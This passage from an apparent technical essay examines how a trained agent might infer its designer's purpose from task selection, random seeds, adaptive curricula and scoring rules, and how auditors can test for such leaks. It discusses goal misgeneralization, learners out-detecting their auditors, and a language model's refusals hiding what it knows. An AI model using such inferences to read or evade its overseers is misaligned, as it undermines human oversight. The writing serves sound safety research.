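Teaching has a disadvantage that random examples avoid. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers a toy with a squeaker, a light, a musical pad and a mirror. For one group, an adult announced that she would show how the toy worked and then made it squeak. A second group got the same lesson, but the adult broke off immediately afterwards to attend to something else. A third group saw her set off the squeaker as if by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. All the children then played with the toy alone.

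*Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 148 preschoolers and another toy with four functions. In two of the groups, the children found the first function themselves, and the adult then either told them that this was how to play with the toy or only praised them. The table gives the group averages from both studies, except for the group in the second study that played without intervention.

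| Study | How the child met the first function | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonawitz and colleagues | Adult taught it | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| | Adult taught it, then broke off | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| | Adult set it off, seemingly by accident | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| | No demonstration | 6.15 | 1.15 |
| Zsoldos and Király | Adult taught it | 4.44 | 0.72 |
| | Adult showed it, then broke off | 6.16 | 1.34 |
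| | Child found it, adult said this was how to play | 5.75 | 1.09 |
| | Child found it, adult only praised | 6.09 | 1.03 |

The children's behaviour in the earlier study fits the two equations. If a knowledgeable adult demonstrates only a squeak, there is probably nothing else to find. An accident or an unfinished lesson doesn't support that conclusion, and children in those groups explored more. The taught children spent 68 per cent of their playing time on the squeaker, compared with 38 per cent for children in the accident group.

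A second experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues, with 64 children, included lessons that the child only overheard. Children who overheard a lesson to another child found an average of 0.75 other functions, fairly close to the 0.50 found by children the adult taught directly. Those who overheard the same lesson to their own parent found 1.31. The proposed explanation is that a teacher picks examples to suit what her pupil doesn't know, and that children assume other children know about as much as they do. Bonawitz and colleagues concede that the children may have paid less attention when the pupil was a parent, although they learned about the squeak equally well. If the explanation is right, mazes that another firm made to teach its own agent could have the same effect as a lesson to another child, on any learner that took the other agent to be like itself.

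The 2025 results suggest that instruction narrows exploration mainly when it comes with a demonstration. Children who heard an adult endorse their own discovery spent as much of their time on it as the taught children did, but they kept trying other things. The evidence for this is moderate. The taught group tried significantly fewer kinds of action than the other three groups in the table, but the difference in functions found did not pass the study's corrected threshold. That difference was significant when the taught group was compared separately with children who played without any intervention and with children whose demonstration the adult broke off. When the researchers pooled the groups, instruction in general was associated with fewer kinds of action. They also replaced ten children in the two self-discovery groups who would not or could not find a function, so the children in those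 groups may have been keener explorers than average.

If a firm can't remove every kind of help, this is a reason to remove worked examples before removing feedback on what the agent has found for itself. But feedback still shows the agent that somebody has views about what it should find.

A new maze agent, unlike a preschooler, hasn't spent years with adults who teach it, so it would learn to treat whatever it hasn't seen as absent only if doing so had worked in training. If its recordings always demonstrated every lever that mattered, the agent would learn to ignore the others, and might later ignore an emergency stop in the warehouse that nobody had thought to demonstrate. If the examples are random, a lever that hasn't come up may still do something, so the agent has a reason to try it. This benefit doesn't depend on hiding the teacher. The children whose lesson was interrupted also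 explored widely, and telling the agent that its lessons are incomplete might also work, though it would confirm that the agent has a teacher.

Removing teaching matters less when the agent doesn't need an exact answer. After 100 random doors, about 20 possible thresholds remain on average, which is probably good enough for a robot that can take a wider door. It also matters less if the agent can choose its own examples. The agent could find the exact threshold within ten doors by always trying the door in the middle of the remaining range. The firm would only have to put all 1,000 doors within reach, and its knowledge of the threshold would not affect which doors the agent tried. The search is this fast because each result rules out about half the possibilities. If only door 413 opened, the agent would need about 500 tries on average, while a teacher could show it the right door at once.

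## Keeping the designer's choices out of selection and scoring

Designer blinding requires choosing all the agent's mazes and scoring rules before training, when nobody yet knows how the agent will do.

### A procedure for blinding the designer

The table gives five steps, with a typical breach of each and the trace it might leave in the stream.

| Step | Typical breach | What the learner might notice |
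|---|---|---|
| Write down the generator and all its settings, and leave a copy with someone outside the team | Somebody adjusts a setting halfway through | The frequency of some feature changes at one point and stays changed |
| Take the random seeds from an outside source, after handing over the copy | Somebody tries many seeds and keeps the favourites | Batches resemble each other more than chance allows |
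| Use every task that the generator produces | Somebody looks through the tasks and rejects some | A kind of task that ought to turn up never does |
| Fix the length of training in advance | Somebody stops a run once the results look good | Runs tend to end just after a success |
| Score every task by one written rule | Somebody adds a penalty or raises a reward | The same action earns a different score than before |

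The written copy should cover awkward cases, such as a computer crash or a maze with no route to the exit, so that nobody has to decide about them later. A program may discard impossible mazes if the copy includes the rule for doing so. If a person discards mazes by eye, the missing kinds can become obvious, because a kind that makes up 1 per cent of the generator's output would be absent from 1,000 mazes in a row by chance only about once in 23,000 times.

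A small adjustment takes longer to detect. Suppose somebody raises the share of mazes containing a loop from 30 to 35 per cent. Each maze then gives about 0.008 bits of evidence for the change, so even a learner looking for exactly this change would need about 1,200 mazes to reach odds of 1,000 to 1.

The seeds should come from outside because a team that picks its own can test them in the generator first. The winning numbers of a public lottery would work if the draw takes place after the team has handed over the copy. Suppose a tenth of the mazes have aisles, and for each batch of 100 the team tries 1,024 seeds and keeps the one that produces the most mazes with aisles. A typical batch would then have about 21 such mazes instead of 10. A learner that didn't know the settings might conclude that a fifth of all mazes have aisles. But if that were the true share, unselected batches would mostly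 have between 13 and 29 mazes with aisles, whereas the selected batches would nearly always have between 19 and 23.

The fourth step is the hardest to keep, because an agent may start to do something dangerous. Clinical trials handle this with an independent committee that can see results hidden from the trial's own staff and can stop the trial. The firm could appoint a similar committee with no power over the mazes or the scoring. An emergency stop would still break the blinding, but that is a minor drawback. If the firm trains several agents, the stopping rule should also specify which one it will keep, since picking a favourite afterwards would add to the leak.

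### When staff can guess what comes next

Random assignment in a trial protects the result only if the staff who enrol patients can't tell which treatment the next patient will get. Kenneth Schulz's *Subverting Randomization in Controlled Trials* (1995) collects anonymous accounts of staff who found out, some by holding the sealed envelopes up to a light and others by searching the lead investigator's office for the code. Staff who know the next assignment can hold back a frail patient until a placebo comes up, which makes the drug look better than it is.

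Sometimes they don't need the code. To keep the two groups equal in size, many trials use permuted blocks, such as two drugs and two placebos in random order for every four patients. Anyone who knows the block size and the previous assignments can always work out the fourth, and can work out the third whenever the first two were the same. That makes a third of all assignments certain, and the best guesses will be right about 71 per cent of the time overall, compared with 50 per cent for coin tosses. (Trial statisticians use a blinding index to measure how well people can guess which treatment somebody received.)

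The firm would face the same problem if each block of 16 mazes contained each of its 16 grid sizes once. Staff who never choose a maze may still choose when to restart an agent or which of two agents gets the next batch, and if they can predict the batch, they can time the decision to favour one agent. The agent can also predict sizes by keeping track of those it has already met in the block, which saves it about 1.2 bits per maze, although this pattern has nothing to do with parcels. Blocks aren't worth this trouble in a long stream, because independent draws would give each size about 62,500 mazes in a million, usually to within half a per cent.

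### Curricula that depend on the learner

Designer blinding excludes adaptive curricula, which often train agents better than random tasks do. Most of the evidence comes from unsupervised environment design. In this field, the designer leaves some features of an environment open, such as the positions of walls, and each way of filling them in is a level. A program called the teacher chooses which levels the learner gets. The field treats a teacher that picks levels purely at random as a special case, called domain randomization.

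Many teachers look for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible score and the learner's own:

regret = best achievable score on the level − learner's score on the level.

An impossible level has no regret, because nobody could do better on it. In the ideal version, the teacher tries to maximize regret and the learner tries to minimize it. If they reach a point where neither can improve, the learner's worst regret on any level is as low as it can be, which is called minimax regret.

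The best achievable score is usually unknown, so some methods train a second agent for comparison. Others use the best score so far on the level, or look for places where the learner did better than it had predicted. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found that two common estimates of regret mostly followed the learner's success rate. On the levels these methods had saved for practice, the learner already succeeded 84 to 97 per cent of the time on average.

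Rutherford and colleagues chose levels by learnability instead, a measure from earlier work:

learnability = p(1 − p),

where p is the learner's success rate on the level. One way to read this is as the chance of a success to learn from, p, times the room for improvement, 1 − p. It is highest, at 0.25, when the learner succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.09 at 90 per cent and to zero for levels that the learner always or never solves. With the default settings, their program tries the learner on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and draws half the training levels from these and half from the ordinary generator. It repeats the search after every 50 rounds of training.

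All these methods break the blinding, because the learner's results determine its tasks, but they don't necessarily reveal more about the designer's purpose. If a program selects the levels by a rule that nobody changes, the purpose can still reach the tasks only through choices made in advance, so the ceiling on the leak still holds if the rule is counted among those choices. However, the stream now shows that something tracks the learner and picks tasks to improve it. A learner that predicts its tasks could also predict each one slightly better by estimating its own success rate, as the selecting program does.

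### What plain random sampling costs

Random sampling does well at simple tasks. In a simulated robot-navigation problem, Rutherford and colleagues found that all the methods solved about the same share of random levels. Learnability showed an advantage when they drew 10,000 solvable levels and compared the agents on the levels where each did worst. The same happened in a standard set of grid mazes, where most methods also did about equally well on hand-made tests. When four robots had to move around each other, learnability clearly did better than random sampling, but the regret methods did not.

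Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, likewise describe random sampling as competitive in simple environments but weaker in complex ones. They extended learnability to tasks with more than two outcomes by favouring levels on which the learner's scores vary a lot and average close to its usual score. Their method beat earlier ones in two of three environments. They also discuss a problem with choosing levels by regret, even when regret is measured exactly. If missing information keeps the learner from scoring above 0.7 on a level where 1 is possible, its regret never falls below 0.3 however much it practises, and the teacher may keep choosing that level after the learner has nothing left to learn from it.

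A single feature can make random levels much less useful. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) added a key and a locked door to grid mazes. In most random mazes the agent can walk around the door, so it rarely needs the key. Choosing levels by learnability also worked poorly, perhaps because it considers only whether the agent succeeded. Their own method did better than both approaches, and its lead over methods that save and reuse random levels grew with maze size. It takes about four times as long to train. It is also almost the opposite of blinding, because it builds each maze while the agent explores it, so what lies around a corner can depend on how the agent got there.

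*PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) chose levels by how far a trial round of learning moved the network's parameters. In grid mazes unlike those in training, the middle half of its results averaged 0.964, compared with 0.808 for the best earlier method. A designer who used this method would select tasks by the learner's inner state as well as its results.

The clearest estimate of how much blinding might lower performance comes from Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight their way down through several floors. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026), a language model wrote new levels in response to an agent's results. After 2 billion steps, agents trained this way averaged 48.55 in unfamiliar worlds. The best alternative, giving the agent a new random world each time, scored 41.59, at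 least as high as having a program pick worlds by regret or learnability.

When the language model saw neither the agent's results nor an earlier level to build on, the score dropped to 41.12, so nearly all of the benefit depended on information that a blinded designer couldn't use. The largest differences, which aren't visible in the average, were in skills that come late in the game. The agents trained on tailored levels defeated a gnome warrior in 15 per cent of games, and those trained by the other methods never did.

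Some of the apparent benefit of adapting tasks to the learner may come from the tasks being easier. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, taught five simulated four-legged robots to cross rough ground, using 14 curricula and 350 training runs. Three of the curricula were entirely random. One drew terrain from the full range of slopes, steps and gaps, another shrank every level to a tenth of full difficulty, and the third drew a difficulty at random for each level. The table gives success rates in per cent on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, and on structured terrain, such as stairs and trenches, that no method used in training.

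| Robot and test | Random, full range | Random, easy | Random, mixed difficulty | Best adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK, random terrain | 84.5 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| W01-TEK, structured terrain | 52.5 | 55.4 | 58.5 | 59.0 |
| Go1, random terrain | 34.9 | 61.6 | 61.2 | 64.0 |
| Go1, structured terrain | 30.2 | 38.6 | 42.5 | 45.8 |
| Go2, random terrain | 20.0 | 33.2 | 25.9 | 34.1 |
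| Go2, structured terrain | 20.4 | 23.8 | 27.4 | 33.4 |
| Barkour, random terrain | 20.9 | 59.5 | 36.4 | 60.1 |
| Barkour, structured terrain | 22.3 | 28.3 | 34.2 | 45.2 |
| Spot, random terrain | 14.9 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 17.9 |
| Spot, structured terrain | 9.9 | 8.0 | 11.8 | 23.2 |

Sampling from the full range was never among the best methods. But on random terrain, one of the easier random curricula always came within 2.4 points of the best adaptive method, even though the comparison favors the adaptive methods because the last column takes the best of eleven. The gap was wider on structured terrain, up to 11.4 points, so adapting to the learner seemed to help with unfamiliar terrain.

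A blinded designer can use an easier or mixed range, as long as the written copy includes it. Choosing the range well requires a rough idea of what the learner can do. Gilewicz and colleagues set theirs to suit the W01-TEK, and on three of the other robots no method solved more than 5 per cent of the terrain at full difficulty. The firm could settle the range by trying its generator on a throwaway agent before handing over the copy.

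### Random tasks and the wrong goal

Plain random sampling can also make a learning system less safe. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was in the top left corner in most of the training mazes, so the mouse could score well by always going there. A mouse that learns to do this still runs later mazes skilfully, but it heads for the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. This is called goal misgeneralization because the learner's skills carry over to new situations but serve the wrong goal.

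If scores range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in a share α of the mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most α on average. Training that stops within α of the best average may therefore never correct this habit. A teacher that looks for high regret would find the mazes where the corner is wrong and train the mouse mostly on those until its behaviour changed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a learner's worst regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible, its average score on any new mixture of the same levels will be within that margin of the best possible, at least when it can see the whole level.

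In two of the three environments, random sampling produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1 per cent was enough. In the corner mazes, all the regret methods learned the right goal at 1 per cent. But in a game of keys and chests, one of them did worse than random sampling, because agents achieved the best score too rarely for the program to estimate it properly. The experiments did not test learnability.

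If the firm's exits are always along one wall, its agent may learn to go to that wall. Staff who notice this during training would want to change the mazes, but they can't under a blinded procedure, so they would have to start again with a new generator. Random sampling is only part of the cause, because the researchers deliberately put the cheese in the corner in most of the mazes. If the generator placed it in any square with equal probability, the cheese and the corner would be in different places in nearly every maze. A blinded designer therefore has an extra reason to randomize each feature separately, which would also remove a clue to the firm's warehouse.

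### What a learner can tell from its own success rate

An adaptive curriculum leaves a trace in the learner's results even if each task looks ordinary. Suppose a competent agent would solve 90 per cent of randomly drawn mazes, but selection keeps its success rate at 50 per cent. It fails five times as often under selection as it would with random mazes, so each failure favours selection by 5 to 1. Each success favours random mazes, but only by 1.8 to 1. On average, an outcome carries

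0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.74 bits

of evidence for selection. After 14 mazes, half of them failures, the odds have moved by a factor of nearly 1,300.

The agent can make this calculation only if it has some idea of how it would do on unselected mazes. If it has seen only selected mazes, a success rate of 50 per cent could equally mean that the generator makes hard mazes. It might get the comparison by training on a mixture like that of Rutherford and colleagues, which by default includes equal numbers of selected and unselected levels. It could also notice that its success rate isn't rising, whereas an improving agent would solve more and more of the mazes from a fixed generator. In the Craftax experiment, the average success rate on the generated levels stayed near 50 per cent throughout, although the agent was getting better at the game.

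The real difference in success rates may be smaller than in the example. Rutherford and colleagues report that their learner solved 59 per cent of attempts on the selected levels and 69 per cent on all sampled levels. At those rates, one outcome carries only about 0.03 bits of evidence, and an agent would need about 310 tasks to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. But the learner solved most ordinary levels either nearly always or hardly ever, whereas its results on the selected levels were mixed. Two attempts at the same level would have different results about 44 per cent of the time for a selected level and roughly 2 per cent of the time for an ordinary one. An agent that tries each level twice could therefore reach the same odds with about seven levels.

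This evidence shows that something selects tasks by difficulty. It reveals little about why, since almost any designer would want the agent to improve.

The firm probably wouldn't avoid the problem by giving a new agent the list of mazes that an adaptive curriculum chose for another agent. The new agent's tasks wouldn't depend on anyone's knowledge of it, but similar networks tend to learn things in a similar order, as Wu and colleagues found with image classifiers. The new agent would therefore probably also solve about half its mazes and could draw the same conclusion.

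### What the scoring rule reveals

Even if nobody selects anything, an agent can learn from its scores what somebody counts as success. In the navigation task of Rutherford and colleagues, for example, the robot earns 4 points for reaching its goal and a little for each step towards it. It loses 4 points for a collision, 0.1 for each step within 40 centimetres of an obstacle, and 0.01 for every step. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so a collision loses the robot as many points as 40 seconds of delay, and a step too close to an obstacle loses it as many as one second. An agent could learn these relative penalties in completely random surroundings, and they suit a machine that can break things and is expected to be quick.

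Rutherford and colleagues included the small rewards and penalties because the task is difficult. The firm would reveal less if it gave only one point for reaching the exit, but its agent would then lose the graded feedback that makes long mazes learnable. Instead, the generator could draw the penalties for collisions and delays separately for each maze and show them to the agent. The agent would learn to respect whatever penalties it is given, and the firm would set its own when the agent starts work in the warehouse. The agent would still know that somebody might care about collisions. It would also practise crashing into things whenever the penalty was low, and a warehouse robot should not have that habit.

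A scoring rule that changes with the learner leaves a more obvious trace. In the Craftax experiment, agents tended to ignore the goals of their tailored levels because the game already rewarded simple things such as eating and collecting materials. Mitsides and colleagues therefore added a bonus for reaching the level's goal, worth at least twice the agent's average score in the previous round. An agent that averaged 20 points would get at least 40 for reaching the goal, and at least 90 once it averaged 45. The bonus adjusts automatically, but an agent that remembered its earlier rewards could see it rise with its own ability. A blinded designer could set one large bonus at the start, but would have to guess how good the agent would become.

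## Testing the stream for regularities that remain

A firm that has randomized its mazes, shuffled them and fixed its scoring rule in advance may still have missed some regularities. It can look for them by compressing the stream, training a model to predict the next task, training a classifier to tell the stream from a reference stream, and examining the learner itself. The firm should run the first three tests on mazes made from practice seeds, before it hands over its written copy. If staff test the real stream and replace the batches that fail, they are selecting tasks again.

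The result of any of these tests means little on its own. Mazes have some regularities whoever designs them, so the firm must compare each result with what the same test gives on a stream that carries no sign of its designer. Because no such stream is available, somebody has to choose a substitute, and that choice determines which regularities the test can find.

### Compressing the stream

A file compressor shortens a file by finding repetition in it. If each square of a maze independently has a one-in-three chance of being a wall, even an ideal compressor needs about 0.92 bits per square. If a file of mazes stored at one bit per square shrinks by 8 per cent, the reduction may therefore reflect only the density of walls.

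If the file of mazes compresses better than nearly all of 1,000 copies with the mazes shuffled, the order of the mazes has a pattern. For example, a list of a million grid sizes compresses to 500,000 bytes in random order but to only a few dozen when sorted from smallest to largest. This test can't detect patterns within the mazes themselves, because the shuffled copies contain the same mazes.

Compressing the stream takes little computation, but it can miss small regularities. Suppose the exit is on the left in 52 per cent of mazes instead of 50. An ideal compressor could use this bias to save about 144 bytes over a million mazes. If each maze takes 100 bits, the file is 12.5 million bytes, and an ordinary compressor would probably miss the bias.

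### Predicting the next task

A neural network can find subtler patterns. The firm trains one on most of the practice stream and measures its log loss on the rest. It compares this loss with the one it calculates for a predictor given the generator's settings. If the network reliably does better, it has found something the settings don't describe, such as a programming error or a person's interference. If the network only matches the predictor, the stream follows its settings, but the settings may still put aisles in every maze.

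The network might also find a pattern in the random numbers, because computers usually produce these by arithmetic. A linear congruential generator makes each number from the previous one:

xₜ₊₁ = (a·xₜ + c) mod m,

where "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on sequences of this kind and tested them on values of a and c that they had not met. With m fixed, the networks learned to predict the next number for m as large as 2³², or about 4.3 billion. For m = 2,048, a transformer with a single layer was enough. It exploited a weakness of these generators. When m is a power of two, the lowest binary digit repeats every two steps, the next every four, and so on, so the network could copy the low digits from earlier in the sequence. When m was new as well, the networks needed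 at least three layers and succeeded only up to 2¹⁶.

Permuted congruential generators are harder to predict because they shift, mix and drop digits before releasing each number. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) found that transformers could still predict them for m up to 2²². The networks had to see about ½√m numbers to reach 90 per cent accuracy, or 128 numbers for m = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for m = 2²². From m = 2²⁰ upwards, training failed within the available budget unless it built on a network that had already learned to predict generators with a smaller m. In a simpler variant with m = 2¹⁶ that released only one binary digit at a time, a network reached 95 per cent accuracy by the 256th digit.

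The default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library, belongs to this family but has m = 2¹²⁸. If the square-root rule held that far, a network would need to see about 9 × 10¹⁸ numbers before it could predict the next one. The maze agent has an even harder task, because it sees mazes instead of the numbers used to generate them. It almost certainly won't learn to predict the generator, and doing so would teach it nothing about parcels.

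The firm can still remove most of the doubt by using a cryptographic generator. As *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) explains, cryptographers call a generator pseudorandom if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell its output from true randomness with more than a negligible advantage. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, though the best candidates have survived extensive study. Under this definition, randomness depends on the observer's computing power. The prediction test is limited in the same way, because a larger learner may be able to predict a stream that the firm's small network cannot.

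### Telling the stream from a reference

In the classifier test, a network is trained to classify mazes as coming from the firm's stream or a reference stream. The firm then tests it on new mazes. If the network is right only half the time, it has detected no difference between the streams.

In *Adaptive Procedural Task Generation for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Fang, Savarese and colleagues (2020) built a classifier like this for another purpose, to help an agent solve a difficult target task that gave no reward until the end. A generator made easier practice tasks and gradually moved them towards the target. From all the states, actions and rewards in one attempt, a "task discriminator" estimated the probability that the attempt took place in the target task. The generator adjusted its tasks to raise this probability while keeping the agent's expected score above a set minimum. In one grid,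 the goal began near the agent with few obstacles in between. It had moved towards the far corner by 30,000 steps, and at around 45,000 steps the generator added a locked door and a distant key.

To turn this into an audit, the firm would replace the target task with a reference stream. Suppose that a tenth of the firm's mazes have aisles, no reference maze does, and the two streams otherwise match. If the discriminator gets equal numbers of mazes from each stream, a maze with aisles must be the firm's, and a maze without them is the firm's with a probability of 0.9/1.9, or 47 per cent. Even a perfect discriminator will therefore classify only 55 per cent of the mazes correctly on average, which could be mistaken for chance in a small sample.

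The firm should score the discriminator's probabilities by log loss instead of counting its correct guesses. The probabilities beat a constant answer of 50 per cent by 0.052 bits per maze, while the right and wrong guesses alone provide only 0.007 bits. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 that the streams differ therefore takes about 190 mazes with log loss, instead of about 1,400.

A discriminator that uses the agent's attempts can find only differences that the agent encounters. Fang and colleagues point out that finding every difference would require data from arbitrary behaviour, and they settled for tasks that looked the same to the agent they were training. If the firm's agent never goes near an aisle during the test, the discriminator will not detect the aisles until the agent explores more widely.

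The reference also matters a great deal. Fang and colleagues used the target task, the one they wanted the agent to solve, as their reference. A generator that completely fooled their discriminator would have reproduced that task, which is about the worst result for someone hiding a purpose. The firm needs its stream to resemble what designers with other purposes would have made.

One way to get such a reference is to have teams with eight different purposes set up generators, then train a classifier to guess the purpose from a batch of mazes. A classifier that gave every purpose equal probability would have a loss of 3 bits per guess. If the trained classifier's average loss is 2.4 bits, the stream leaks at least 0.6 bits about the purpose per batch, and a better classifier might find more. Each purpose would also need several teams, because with only one, the classifier might learn that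 team's programming habits instead.

### Traces in collections of images and text

Classifiers are good at finding such habits. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, revived a 2011 game called "Name That Dataset" with three large, varied collections of web images. A network trained on a million images from each collection correctly identified the source of a new image 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers averaged 45.4 per cent, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4 per cent.

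Liu and He also ran a control that any test of this kind needs. They drew three sets of images from a single collection and trained a network to tell them apart. The network could memorize the sets if they were small enough, but it did no better than chance on new images. If the firm's classifier can separate two random samples of the same stream, the test is faulty.

It is harder to tell which features the classifier uses. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and reduced the resolution, and accuracy mostly stayed above 75 per cent. They took this as a sign that the network used more than low-level traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute much of the success to image size. The collections store their pictures at different typical resolutions, and shrinking them all to a common size leaves faint marks. Networks identified the source collection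 from these marks alone 88 to 89 per cent of the time, slightly more often than from the pictures. Saleknia and Sabokrou also generated 1,000 meaningless textures at a size common in one collection, and each of three networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to that collection.

When they grouped images by content without using the source labels, the groups matched the collections only 47 per cent of the time. They conclude that the collections differ much less in content than the classifiers' results suggest. That is probably right, but grouping picks up only the most prominent differences. A simple classifier trained with the labels on the same image descriptions scored 67 per cent, although traces of image size may account for some of that accuracy.

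The firm could make the same mistake if its own program and the reference program write mazes in slightly different formats. A classifier could then identify the source of nearly every maze from its format alone, and the firm would learn nothing about its aisles. Before comparing the streams, the firm should convert both to the form the agent will see.

Text shows similar traces. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) tested whether a network could tell apart collections that different teams had filtered by similar methods from the same public archive of web pages. The network was 74.8 per cent accurate on three collections and 88 per cent accurate on two of them, where two machine learning researchers averaged 63 per cent. If each of the two collections is mistaken for the other equally often, one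 passage gives the network about 0.47 bits of evidence and a person about 0.05. The network would then need some 21 passages to reach odds of 1,000 to 1, and a person about 200.

Having another language model rewrite every passage only partly disguised the source. The classifiers' accuracy at telling the two collections apart fell from 87.4 per cent to between 83.2 and 66.0, with the lowest figure when the instructions were to drop most of the formatting. The teams that made the collections started from the same archive and differed mainly in how they filtered it, so they were much like designers who run one generator with different settings. However, the classifiers trained on labelled examples from each team, and nobody tested whether they could infer what any team wanted.

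### What an auditor can miss

People reading passages did worse than the network partly because each passage told them less. An auditor also reads far fewer examples than a learner. Suppose again that the exit is on the left in 52 per cent of the firm's mazes, where a fair generator would put it there in half. On average, each maze carries

0.52 × log₂(0.52/0.5) + 0.48 × log₂(0.48/0.5) ≈ 0.00115 bits

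of evidence for the bias. An auditor who reads 500 mazes gains about 0.6 bits, enough to move even odds to about 1.5 to 1. Odds of 1,000 to 1 take 10 bits, or about 8,600 mazes. A learner that sees a million mazes gains over 1,100 bits. The table gives the same figures for other biases.

| Share of mazes with the feature | Bits from 500 mazes | Mazes needed for odds of 1,000 to 1 | Bits from a million mazes |
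|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14.5 | 343 | 29,000 |
| 55% | 3.6 | 1,380 | 7,200 |
| 52% | 0.6 | 8,600 | 1,150 |
| 51% | 0.14 | 34,500 | 290 |
| 50.1% | 0.001 | 3.5 million | 2.9 |

Halving the bias quarters the evidence from each maze, so the auditor needs about four times as many mazes. The figures are averages, so with 8,600 mazes the auditor will fall short of the required odds about half the time. A 95 per cent chance of reaching them takes roughly 20,000 mazes.

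The calculation assumes that the auditor already suspects the position of the exit. An auditor who checks 1,000 features will find some that look uneven by luck. Allowing for this takes about 10 more bits, which doubles the number of mazes to about 17,000. The learner has to allow for luck too, but 10 bits out of 1,100 hardly matter. A learner trained at scale can therefore detect a regularity that its auditor cannot. Training may give it little incentive to do so, since using the regularity would save only 0.00115 bits of the 100 needed to predict each maze.

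The auditor can catch up with the agent by using a program to examine the mazes. With a fixed generator, the firm can produce ten million practice mazes, ten times as many as the agent will see. If a bias gives the program less than 10 bits of evidence over ten million mazes, it gives the agent at most about 1 bit over one million. This doesn't work with an adaptive curriculum, because its tasks don't exist until the agent has started training. The program also has to measure the right features, which is the main reason to use a trained classifier as well as a list of checks.

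### Examining the learner

The remaining test looks for traces in the agent after training. It uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal state without changing the network. Liu and He trained a network on their three collections without labelling the images by source, then trained a single-layer probe to identify each image's source from the network's internal description of it. The probe was right 78.4 per cent of the time, compared with 82.9 per cent for a network of the same design trained directly to identify the source. A learner can evidently carry information about the source of its data even when it isn't trained to identify that source.

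However, the probe scored nearly as well, 76.2 per cent, on a network trained only on a different collection. It succeeded mostly because any good description of an image preserves the differences between collections, not because the network had learned about them. The firm would therefore need to probe a second agent trained on the reference stream. If the probe distinguishes warehouse mazes from other mazes equally well in both agents, the result shows only that both agents represent visible features such as aisles.

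Traces can also appear in a trained system's output. Mansour and Heckel generated text with language models trained on the different collections, and a classifier trained only on the original collections could identify which one each model had been trained on. The firm could similarly check whether its agent's routes through unfamiliar mazes reveal which generator the agent was trained on.

Some large language models can go further and name the person who wrote a text. The journalist Kelsey Piper described this in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* quotes her result that Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the most likely author of 125 words from an unpublished draft, while ChatGPT guessed another writer. The columnist Megan McArdle had to supply 1,132 words of an unpublished novel before Claude identified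 her, according to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026). *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (2026) describes custom code written in 2023 to identify authors within a small group, a job that now takes a one-line request.

These are anecdotes, but the failures are also informative. SFist's *writer discovers claude opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) reports that Piper's friends who had published little were harder to identify. In one case the model failed to identify the author of a private message but named two of her close friends, who had written more in public. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* is more systematic, but its agents searched the web and used facts from online profiles, so it doesn't show how much style alone reveals.

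A model can name an author only if it has seen that author's writing, or something close to it. A new maze agent has no mazes from other firms to compare with its own, so it could at most detect a style without connecting it to anyone.

Asking a system what it knows is also an unreliable test. *claude doesn't know who you are* describes a test of Opus 4.8 on a little-known author whom the previous version, Opus 4.7, had identified. Opus 4.8 refused much more often, and its guesses were consistently wrong. A refusal doesn't show whether the system knows the answer. Probing its internal state avoids this problem.

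### Scoring guesses about the purpose

Clinical trials have a ready-made way to score such guesses. At the end of a trial, patients say whether they think they received the drug or the placebo, or that they don't know. The blinding index devised by Bang and colleagues is calculated separately for each group:

index = (number of right guesses − number of wrong guesses) / number of people in the group.

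It is 1 if everybody guesses right, 0 if the right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if everybody guesses wrong.

To adapt it, the firm could train 100 small agents on its own stream and 100 on a hospital's, then use a probe to predict each agent's training stream from the agent's internal state. The probe gives no answer when its confidence is low. It must be trained on other agents, since otherwise it could memorize these 200. The table shows an invented result.

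| Stream the agent trained on | Probe guesses "parcels" | Probe guesses "hospital" | No answer | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel firm's | 46 | 24 | 30 | 0.22 |
| Hospital's | 42 | 28 | 30 | −0.14 |

The probe favours "parcels" for both the firm's agents and the hospital's. The average of the two indices is 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.06, so the probe may be doing no better than chance. A firm that tested only its own agents would see an index of 0.22, nearly three standard errors above zero, and conclude that the purpose had leaked.

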